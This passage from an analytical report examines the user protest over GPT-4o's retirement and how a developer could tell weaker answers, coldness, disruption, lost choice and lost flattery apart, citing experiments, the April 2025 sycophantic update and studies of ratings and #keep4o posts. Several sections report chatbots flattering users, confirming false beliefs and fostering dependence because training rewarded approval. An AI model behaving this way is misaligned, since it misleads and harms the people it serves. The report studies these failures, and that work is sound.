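The five explanations for a protest predict different findings for a developer investigating it. The table lists these predictions, which are deductions, for each explanation on its own. A real protest will involve several of the explanations at once.

| Explanation | Blind comparison | Task results | Following weeks | If users can go back to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
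| Weaker answers | Old model wins on the affected tasks | Worse on those tasks | Complaints last until the developer fixes the fault | People return for those tasks and do better work |
| Colder or preachier manner | Old model wins, but loses its lead over a warm, frank version | About the same | Complaints last, though some people get used to it | People return, unless the new model offers a warmer tone |
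| Disruption | No clear winner among people new to both | Regular users do worse for a time; newcomers do not | Fades as people adapt; grief may take longer | Many return at once, then drift away |
| Lost choice | No clear winner | Unchanged | Anger lasts while the choice is missing | Anger ends, though few people use the old model |
| Lost flattery | Old model wins where people hoped for approval | The same or better | May fade or last | People return and stay, but their results do not improve |

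A blind comparison can show when users are protesting disruption or lost choice, because neither gives a judge with no attachment to the old model any reason to prefer it. It is much worse at distinguishing complaints about the new model's coldness from complaints about lost flattery, because hiding the models' names removes the effect of loyalty but people can still enjoy the praise.

This problem affects the double-blind test run after GPT-5's launch by Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations to AI developers. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations about subjects such as life advice and venting, and compared unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%. They also flagged GPT-4o as sycophantic 9% of the time and GPT-5 only 2%.

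Surge AI concluded that users were right to feel they had lost something. Perhaps they were, but some evaluators may have preferred GPT-4o for its flattery. GPT-4o's lead could also easily be chance. If people liked the two models equally, a gap that size would occur about one time in eight, even assuming that every conversation is independent.

Task results can settle whether the answers are weaker, if the tasks can be graded. When people return to an old model, how well they do with it is more informative than how many return. GPT-4o's low use before its retirement could mean that most of the anger was about losing the choice of model, or that it was about disruption that had since faded.

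### Designs that use the predictions

The simplest blind comparison is a vote on single answers. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a public site, built by an anonymous developer, that shows visitors pairs of answers to identical prompts and then tells them which model they favoured. The site is useful for an annoyed user who wants to check her own impression, but its voters are self-selected and don't experience the consequences of following the advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) improves on this by having 500 people discuss a situation from their own lives with flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, labelled only A, B and C, before choosing one.

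A developer could also test a version of the new model with a warmer tone and the same corrections. If judges prefer the old model to the new one but not to this warmer version, they were missing the warmth. If they still prefer the old model, mostly in conversations where it endorsed a doubtful claim, flattery is the likelier reason. People who know the subject should grade the advice separately, without seeing the users' ratings. Long-standing users may recognise their old model by its style, so the developer should ask them to guess which model was the old one and check whether the result depends on those who guessed right.

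To learn about disruption, the developer has to follow people through a real change. In a randomised staged withdrawal, it decides by lot when each user loses the old model. Some might lose it in January and others in March, while a small long-run control group keeps it until the summer. In late March, the developer compares all three:

- If the March group is struggling but the January group has caught up with the control group, the cause was disruption.
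- If the January group's work is still worse than the control group's, the new model probably gives weaker answers.
- If the January group's work is as good or better but its ratings are still lower, it is missing either warmth or flattery, and the blind comparison with a warmer version can help separate the two.

The control group has to keep the old model for months because people's reactions change as they learn. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which proposes a method for estimating long-term effects in online experiments, warns that early results can therefore overstate or understate the lasting effect. When Facebook cut back its notifications, for instance, people visited less at first, but visits gradually recovered and the change eventually produced a gain. Stopping the test after two weeks would have led to the wrong conclusion.

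The developer can test whether users object to losing the choice of model by offering a random half of the users it switched to the new model a menu that includes the old one. It should compare everyone offered the menu with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it, because the people who go back were probably different to begin with. If complaints drop in the group with the menu and hardly anyone in it selects the old model, those users mainly wanted to have the option of going back.

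Staged withdrawal inflates the complaints that the menu is meant to measure, because users talk to each other, and those who lose the model in January will resent those who still have it. A developer with good evidence that the old model endangers some users also cannot ethically keep them on it as a control group. Once it excludes them, the experiment can no longer measure how the change affects them.

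Asking people again after several weeks is cheaper than any of this. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes delayed measures such as regret and progress towards personal goals, which let users consider what happened after the chat. The woman with the coffee cart could say in June whether she was glad she had resigned in March. The developer also has to contact people who have cancelled, because otherwise average satisfaction will rise as unhappy users leave.

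People's later preferences are also an imperfect measure of benefit. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had originally wanted a human. In a related 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations also shifted preferences towards AI, but only when the subject was personal.

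These experiments compared AI with humans, not an old model with a new one. If the same holds between models, a subscriber who gets GPT-4o back may rate it more highly partly because she chose it, and someone who has used GPT-5 for two months may prefer it partly from habit. Staged withdrawal lets the developer check for this by asking the same question of people who have kept the old model and people who have used the new one. The answers mostly reflect habit if each group prefers the model it has, but they deserve more weight if both groups prefer the same one.

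### The objection from autonomy

All these tests rest on the assumption that someone other than the user may decide what counts as a benefit, and many adults will object to that. People often choose comforting things, such as undemanding novels or a friend who always takes their side, without having to prove that these benefit them. A man who lives alone may know that his chatbot flatters him and enjoy it at the end of a bad day, in which case he has made no mistake for a developer to correct.

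The theory does not refute him. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a choice about which self to side with, not an experimental finding. In the worked example, he would dispute that flattery reduces benefit. If each point of flattery added 0.2 to benefit instead of subtracting 0.3, the old model and the better new one would tie at 6.6. If it added 0.5, benefit would equal the rating, and users would be right whenever they said a model had got worse.

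Developers are also poor guardians of users' interests, because they have a financial stake in what they say users need. A company may want to retire a model because it is expensive to run or exposes the company to lawsuits, and it is then convenient to tell customers who complain that they only miss the flattery. Or it may want to keep a flattering model because people pay for it.

This is a strong objection, but it applies to informed choices, and much of the trouble with flattery is that people don't recognise it. The woman with the coffee cart wanted encouragement, but she did not ask for a chatbot that would leave her wages out of the sums. A developer could offer a clearly labelled setting for generous praise, off by default, so that people who want comfort could still get it. If hardly anyone turned it on, that would suggest that users of the old model had valued its praise because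 they believed it.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* suggests a similar compromise, in which the user picks the chatbot's role. The chatbot may disagree with her but has to justify itself, so she hears the other view and can still overrule it.

A person's choice also counts for more once she has tried the alternative and seen the results, as the Facebook participants had when they lowered their valuations. A developer can also let people commit in advance, for example by telling the chatbot on a calm day to be blunt with them about money. It would be informative to see whether they keep the instruction once the bluntness starts to hurt. But if people use both models for months, see how the advice turned out and still want the flattering one for themselves, a developer that appealed to their reflection has little ground for telling them they are wrong.

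A user cannot, however, consent to flattery on behalf of other people it affects. Praise for a bad poem does little harm to anyone else, so a developer can reasonably let a poet choose a model that gushes. The developer has far less reason to let a husband choose a model that takes his side in every quarrel with his wife, who has no say in the setting.

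## Ratings, A/B tests and return rates

A staged withdrawal takes months, but a developer facing a protest usually wants an answer within days. The developer already has some data, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and records of who came back and who cancelled. This data takes little effort to collect and covers the many users who never post a complaint. OpenAI relied on it in April 2025 and released a model so flattering that the company had to withdraw it.

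### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o for that update, each with a slightly different training recipe. The changes included the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial.

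OpenAI then reviewed the candidates in several ways, which it later described. Offline evaluations tested them, without users, on set problems in maths, coding and chat. Safety evaluations mostly checked whether the models would give help that a malicious user could misuse. Experienced staff talked to each model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it.

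No test in this process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering people, as Fortune pointed out at the time. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

The offline results generally looked good. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has not said how large the difference was or how long the test ran.

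Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clearly the team said so. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had called the model's behaviour "slightly off". Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

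OpenAI went with the users' data and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

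Willison (2025) judged that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers disliked a model that turned out to be fine, and a developer that stopped every launch on a hunch would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested this hunch, for instance by giving HH and the existing model a hundred bad business plans and counting how many each one praised.

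OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' judgement, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The volunteers may be the most useful addition, because people who sign up to criticise an unreleased model probably resemble the outspoken users who noticed the problem with HH within hours.

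OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was still sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors. Some people who defended GPT-4o in August had therefore spent part of the summer using a version that OpenAI's chief executive had called too flattering. The episode also shows that comparing each update only with the one before can miss a gradual increase in flattery, because each change may be too small to look alarming.

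### Loud complaints and quiet approval

In April the protesters wanted less flattery, although users in the A/B test had preferred the more flattering version. In August the protesters wanted the flattering model back. A developer therefore can't always trust the data over the complaints, or the reverse.

The two groups in April may have been different people, because a few thousand irritated users can fill social media with complaints while millions enjoy the compliments. They may also have seen different things. Someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations, and may take "this is a brilliant idea" as a verdict on the idea. Once everyone had HH, users could compare screenshots and discover that the chatbot was telling everybody the same thing.

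Flattery may not have been the main reason HH did well. HH combined several changes, and people may have come back because it remembered more about them. To measure the effect of flattery alone, OpenAI would have had to test HH against a version with the same improvements but less flattery.

Later reporting suggests that training on users' approval raises use. In a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025), someone who worked on GPT-4o describes the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump". According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's notes on the same article, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this signal barely improved on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning.

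So people used the model much more, although it was hardly any better at science. That fits the worry about content that keeps people hooked without benefiting them, but doesn't prove it. The model could also have become clearer or more pleasant to work with, which a science test wouldn't measure.

How much a developer can learn from ratings or complaints depends on whether a change added or removed flattery. If a developer cuts flattery and ratings rise anyway, the model has probably improved in some other way, because the loss of praise should have pulled ratings down. If ratings fall, the developer has learned little. OpenAI could take the April complaints of too much praise largely at face value, because missing praise would not lead anyone to complain of too much of it. It could not do the same with the August complaints, since those users may have been protesting because they missed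 the praise.

### Ratings before and after people act

Anthropic has studied how users rate conversations in which a chatbot may be leading them astray. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because the user's own judgement could lose influence over what they think and do.

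The first risk, encouraging false beliefs, overlaps most with sycophancy. Claude most often did this by validating what the user already thought, for instance by answering a theory of persecution with "CONFIRMED". Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The three risks combined were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

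Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern was the same across topics, so it does not arise merely because people rate personal chats more generously than technical ones.

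Conversations received below-average ratings when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them or to have adopted its value judgements. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still received above-average ratings.

The way the researchers identified conversations where users had acted helps explain the drop. They could rely only on what the user wrote in the conversation, which was often an expression of regret. People who have just said they regret a message will naturally press thumbs-down, while someone who was glad they sent it may never have mentioned it again. The study therefore shows that some people come to regret advice of a kind that users tend to rate highly, but not how many.

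The false beliefs are a bigger problem for a developer. Asking people again after a few weeks should pick up regret over a message, and the woman with the coffee cart will learn about her missing wage when the rent is due. But if a chatbot has persuaded a man that his sister is plotting against him, he may never find out that he was wrong, and would then still give the conversation a good rating months later.

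Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it may reflect a helpful answer elsewhere in the chat, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. The people who leave ratings also change over time. Sharma and colleagues note that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may send less feedback about failures, which changes the mix of conversations in the sample. If thumbs ratings differ before and after a new release, part of the difference may come from different people leaving them.

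A more carefully trained reward signal can be less biased than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and still offer little protection. Developers often score replies with a preference model, which is trained to predict which of several answers people would favour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This barely changed how common disempowering replies were. A developer who wants fewer such replies has to train against them directly.

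### Return rates and "Code Orange"

In early 2023, Turley's product team hired an audience measurement company, and OpenAI began to track closely how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because colleagues accustomed to judging research demonstrations asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

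An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is often true. A programmer who opens a tool throughout the day is probably getting work done with it. But a better answer can also reduce visits, because someone who gets a clear explanation of their lease the first time doesn't need to ask again.

People can also return without wanting to. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively after saying they meant to decide things for themselves, and who became distressed about message limits. Severe dependence of this kind appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In a month-long study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use did not necessarily cause these outcomes, since lonely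 people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a high return rate among these users does not show that the product helps them.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees who had access to it. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

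OpenAI could reach that goal without gaining any new users. If 100 people each open ChatGPT on half the days of the month, it averages 50 daily users. If they open it on 52.5% of days instead, that average rises by 5%. Better answers could cause this increase, but so could more praise or stronger dependence.

Turley's diagnosis is also hard to check because other things besides GPT-5 changed that autumn. Google released a popular image generator in August, the month GPT-5 came out, and its Gemini chatbot grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'*. Some people may have used ChatGPT less because they found GPT-5 cold, and others because they wanted to make pictures with Google's tool. Fortune (2026) cited data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users now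 uses several apps, so a person who opens ChatGPT less may still be satisfied with it.

The pressure grew in December, when Altman declared a "code red". Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that his memo called for "better use of user signals". Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers. Eight months earlier, the company had blamed an embarrassing release on too much attention to short-term approval. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had since dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. That may be right, since the company had sycophancy tests by then, but a daily-user target gives staff a reason to interpret borderline results generously.

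### What cancellations can show

No developer appears to have published figures that tie subscription cancellations to a change in a model's personality. Cancellations may seem more serious evidence than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because cancelling takes more effort. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* linked GPT-4o's return in August 2025 to people leaving. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's rate of subscriber defections "remains a challenge", but it gave no number.

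The nearest public substitute comes from companies that analyse consumers' purchases. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude. Almost a quarter of those who had paid for both kept only Claude, while 5% kept only ChatGPT.

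OpenAI retired GPT-4o during those six months, but the receipts do not record why subscribers stayed or left. People who already paid for a rival could leave more easily, whatever they thought of ChatGPT's manner. The analysis may also have missed some cancellations, which would make retention look higher than it was. In January 2025, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* reported an estimate that 71% of subscribers stayed for six months. That estimate came from a different company's data, so the higher figure in 2026 does not show that subscribers had become more loyal.

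People also leave for reasons unrelated to any model. The Information reported in 2025 that more companies were cancelling corporate chatbot subscriptions, and some may have been moving to free options such as Gemini, which Google had begun to include in its office software. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI announced the deal. Over the next few days, removals averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. Those 30 days include GPT-4o's retirement on 13 February, so the retirement probably did not cause a lasting rise in removals of that size. A brief jump might not show in the average, though, and subscribers who cancelled may have kept the app.

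A company's pricing can distort cancellation counts. OpenAI expected its $20 Plus plan to shrink from 44 million subscribers in 2025 to about 9 million in 2026, while its cheaper Go plan grew from 3 million to 112 million, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026). A subscriber who moves from Plus to Go cancels one plan but remains a customer, so the planned drop in Plus subscriptions would overstate how many customers OpenAI lost.

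A developer can remove most of these distractions by comparing cancellations in an A/B test. A price cut or a political scandal affects both groups alike, so any lasting difference between them comes from the model. But the test can't show whether people left because the new model gave worse answers or because it stopped praising them. A short exit survey would pick up the first reason better than the second, since few people will write that they miss being flattered.

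A/B tests can also easily miss small groups of badly affected users. Suppose a developer puts 100,000 people on each version, and about 4% would stop using the chatbot in a given month anyway. If one person in a thousand is so attached to the old model that losing it makes them leave, the new version loses about 96 more people than it otherwise would. But chance typically makes two groups of that size differ by almost 90, so a standard significance test would miss the effect about four times in five.

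### The 0.1% who chose GPT-4o

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 by citing the small share of users, 0.1%, who still chose it each day. But most users couldn't choose it, because only paying subscribers could select a model at all, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

The company also did not say whether "users" meant daily or weekly users of ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed 100 million daily users and estimated that about 100,000 people were affected. That is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the daily audience in the hundreds of millions. The last official weekly figure, which The Decoder reported, was 800 million. The table compares these readings with the 44 million Plus subscribers of 2025 and adds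 an intermediate one for illustration.

| Meaning of "users" | People choosing GPT-4o each day | As a share of Plus subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million a day | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 300 million a day (illustrative) | 300,000 | 0.7% |
| 800 million a week | 800,000 | 1.8% |

Counting only people who could choose the model therefore makes the share roughly two to eighteen times larger. Subscribers to some other paid plans could also select GPT-4o, which would lower the share, but many subscribers don't open ChatGPT every day, which would raise it among those who do.

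OpenAI's main point still holds after the correction. Even on the highest estimate, about 98% of Plus subscribers did not choose GPT-4o on a typical day. But a daily count understates how many people still used the model. If its loyal users chose it one day in three, there were three times as many of them as were counted on a typical day. The count also excludes anyone who had cancelled in frustration during the autumn.

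Rerouting may have further lowered GPT-4o's reported usage. A subscriber who had selected GPT-4o complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, of getting GPT-5's replies more than 90% of the time. That is one person's estimate, but someone with that experience had little reason to keep selecting GPT-4o. OpenAI has not explained whether it counted people who selected GPT-4o or people who received its answers.

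A low share also doesn't measure how much each person stood to lose. OpenAI has taken small percentages seriously elsewhere, working to make ChatGPT safer for the 0.07% of users who, by its estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Total use could not have revealed a loss among GPT-4o's users either. Altman told staff shortly before the retirement that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month, and at that rate new users would replace 0.1% of the total in under eight hours.

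OpenAI could have learned more from how use of GPT-4o fell to 0.1%. It had said in August that it would watch how much people used the model, so it presumably knows how many switched back in the first week and how quickly they stopped using it. If a small group was still using GPT-4o as heavily in January as in August, the company could have looked at what they used it for and given GPT-5.2 the same tasks.

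## What protesters say and how long the protest lasts

OpenAI could not learn from usage counts why some people kept choosing GPT-4o, but thousands of users explained their choice in public. Researchers have since collected their posts on X and Reddit and sorted them by complaint. Unlike a rating or a cancellation, a post can give a reason, but only one the writer was willing to share publicly, and the people who post are seldom typical users.

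### The reasons people gave

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it against ten codes. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o as a tool and 27% described an attachment to it, including 6% that described both. Almost 59% fitted none of the codes.

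People who depended on the model for work had spent months learning its quirks and building routines around its output. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Some users who were attached to the model had named their chatbot and believed that it existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai thinks few posts discussed moving to a rival service because these users believed their chatbot could not move with them.

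The percentages understate how much the two groups overlap. In Lai's codebook, dependence on a tool includes feeling validated by the chatbot and forming a one-sided bond with it, as well as productivity. Some of the 13% may therefore have had little to do with work.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a small relative of the model the protesters wanted back, sorted the posts using Wu's codebook. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts and could assign up to two reasons to each. The right-hand column below gives deductions about which explanations for a protest each reason could fit.

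| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason | Explanations it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Disruption, colder manner, lost flattery |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% | Weaker answers, colder manner, lost flattery |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | Lost choice |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | Weaker answers, colder manner, disruption, lost flattery |
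| Wider public value or ethics | 25.2% | Lost choice, or none of the five |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | Weaker answers, disruption |

Only the reason about rights points to a single explanation. "Style and quality of replies" is especially hard to interpret because it combines warmth and humour with creativity and grasp of context. A developer would need to separate these because changing the tone can restore warmth, but restoring creativity may require retraining the model.

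Wu's codebook has no category for people who miss being praised, and few protesters would have described themselves that way. It does have a category for posts that object to how others portray GPT-4o's users, for example as addicts or victims of sycophancy. About 13% of the posts that made a demand fell into it. Many protesters clearly knew that people suspected them of missing the flattery, and they resented it. Their denials don't rule this out, because people often don't recognise flattery.

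Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, five language models and one person have recoded the reasons, but not the demands, in a sample of 200 posts. The person's agreement with the majority of the models, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80 for the lack of an alternative, and was 0.58 for style and quality. That is good enough to show that all these reasons were common, but the four most frequent are within nine percentage points of each other, so better coding could reorder them. Wu, an independent researcher, also uses the results to argue that users should have a formal role in decisions about retiring models. Wu therefore takes the protesters' side in an ongoing dispute, which is another reason to want more human coders.

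What protesters say also varies by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the change, over 90% of them from X. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the study did not test this, and the two sets of posts may have come from different kinds of user. Naito also gave each post only one category and put doubtful cases in the more emotional one, which may help explain why the English figure is higher than Lai's 27%.

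The hashtag attracts a particular kind of complaint. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou instead studied 668,063 posts from Reddit forums about AI products in general, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to group the complaints. After GPT-5's release, complaints that performance had declined grew most, by 9.3 percentage points, followed by disappointment that the model had not lived up to its publicity. Frustration over removed features, including the loss of GPT-4o as a companion, grew by 6.8 points.

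Complaints under #keep4o were mostly about relationships, while those on general forums were mostly about quality. Both kinds were common, so a developer who read only one source would misjudge the protest. No study of posts can establish their true proportions among users, because the mix depends on where the researcher looks.

### Demands for a choice

Lai also examined whether losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a campaign for users' rights. A program searched each post for words about lost choice and for words about rights, consent or fair treatment. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also made a rights claim, compared with 14.9% of the others.

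Almost all of this difference came from 31 posts that used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made rights claims. Posts that mentioned the loss of choice without such words made rights claims no more often than posts that did not mention it. Unlike rights claims, grief and friendship were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. This fits the idea that losing the choice is a separate grievance.

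The result for the 31 posts is only suggestive, as Lai says. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few people could have written many of the 31. The program may also have counted one complaint twice, since someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on them is already close to demanding a say. Only an experiment, such as offering a random half of users a menu with the old model, could show that removing the choice caused the rights claims.

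Wu's count of demands is more useful to a developer. In 42% of the posts that made demands, users wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In 46%, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, disclose changes or accept responsibility for their effects. They asked for more control over which model they used in about 20%, and for compensation in only 1%. OpenAI could have met many of these demands by giving proper notice and announcing its changes, even if retiring the model was right.

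### Grief as evidence

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared the Replika and GPT-5 protests in a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Boles reports that they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users on both sets of forums described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else.

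Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". Posts about loss are a much smaller group than all posts or all users. An earlier paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), counted mentions of mental-health problems among all 12,793 forum posts it searched from January and February 2023. They rose from 4 posts before the update to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

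The researchers had good reason to attribute the rise in negative posts to the update, because they found no similar rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after Replika launched another feature in June 2023. Forum moderators responded to the distress by posting links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

Software that sorts posts by emotion makes mistakes, however. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 of them because Replika had changed. The software also detected more joy after the update, but this was mainly jokes, irony, nostalgia and affection for the old companion. Even a correct label doesn't establish how serious someone's distress is. "I can't cope" might come from someone in danger or from someone exaggerating for an audience, and a developer has to allow for both.

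So at least some users' grief was real. But grief may not be evidence that the new version is worse, and De Freitas and colleagues tested this with imagined updates. They suspected that people mourn when a companion no longer seems to be the same individual, much as a family may feel they have lost a relative whose personality has changed through illness.

In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined either that an update had made their companion cold or that it had changed nothing. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale:

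| Imagined update | No way back | Can return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

People whose companion had turned cold mourned it less when they had the option to go back, but still more than people whose companion was unchanged. The option increased mourning among people with an unchanged companion, perhaps because it made them suspect that something had changed.

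In another experiment, with 302 users, some imagined an update that only made their companion better at language and at following the emotional context. Their mourning averaged 21, compared with 14 for people who imagined no change. The effect is small (d = 0.36), and people may misjudge how they would react to a real update, but the result shows that an improvement alone can cause some grief. Some users would probably have mourned GPT-4o even if GPT-5 had been as warm and had done everything better.

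Grief is therefore evidence of disruption harm, and a developer should count it as a harm of the change even when the change is right. The developer can often reduce that harm without keeping the old model forever. An MIT Media Lab study of lost AI companions, summarised in *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, recommends advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", chat histories that users can export and read, and a review of the psychological impact before major updates.

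The MIT researchers also advise helping people find new activities and relationships rather than repeatedly trying to restore an earlier version of the chatbot. Luka did the opposite when it restored the old Replika. The experiment with imagined updates suggests that the option to return to the earlier version eases the immediate grief, but it didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether they would have been better off moving on. The MIT study can't show this either, because it relied mainly on public, English-language Reddit posts.

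### How long the protest lasted

After Replika's update, the share of negative posts was higher than before on almost every day until the data stopped at the end of February. The anger therefore lasted at least three and a half weeks. The study does not show whether it would have faded without the restoration in late March.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts from the 46 days before and after GPT-5's release. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Discussion of OpenAI had been getting more negative for years, but only by about 0.1 points a week, so that trend accounts for less than one point of the rise. After every other OpenAI release since ChatGPT, the negative share fell or barely moved, so users evidently don't protest just because a model is new.

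The anger lasted more than a few days. The mix of complaints in roughly the first nine days closely resembled the mix over the full 46, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of changes. Some resemblance was inevitable because the longer period includes the shorter one, but if the protest had been only about the broken switcher on launch day, the complaints would have looked quite different by mid-September.

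Sentiment improved when GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. In the 46 days after the release, negative posts fell by 4.3 points and positive ones rose by 3.1, compared with the 46 days before. Complaints about removed features, reliability and censorship became less common. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, in which people complained less without becoming enthusiastic.

The 10.3 and 4.3 figures have different starting points, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that the mood had recovered by about two-fifths in three months. The pre-GPT-5.1 period began in late September, just as users discovered that OpenAI was rerouting emotional conversations, so some of the improvement may have been recovery from that newer grievance.

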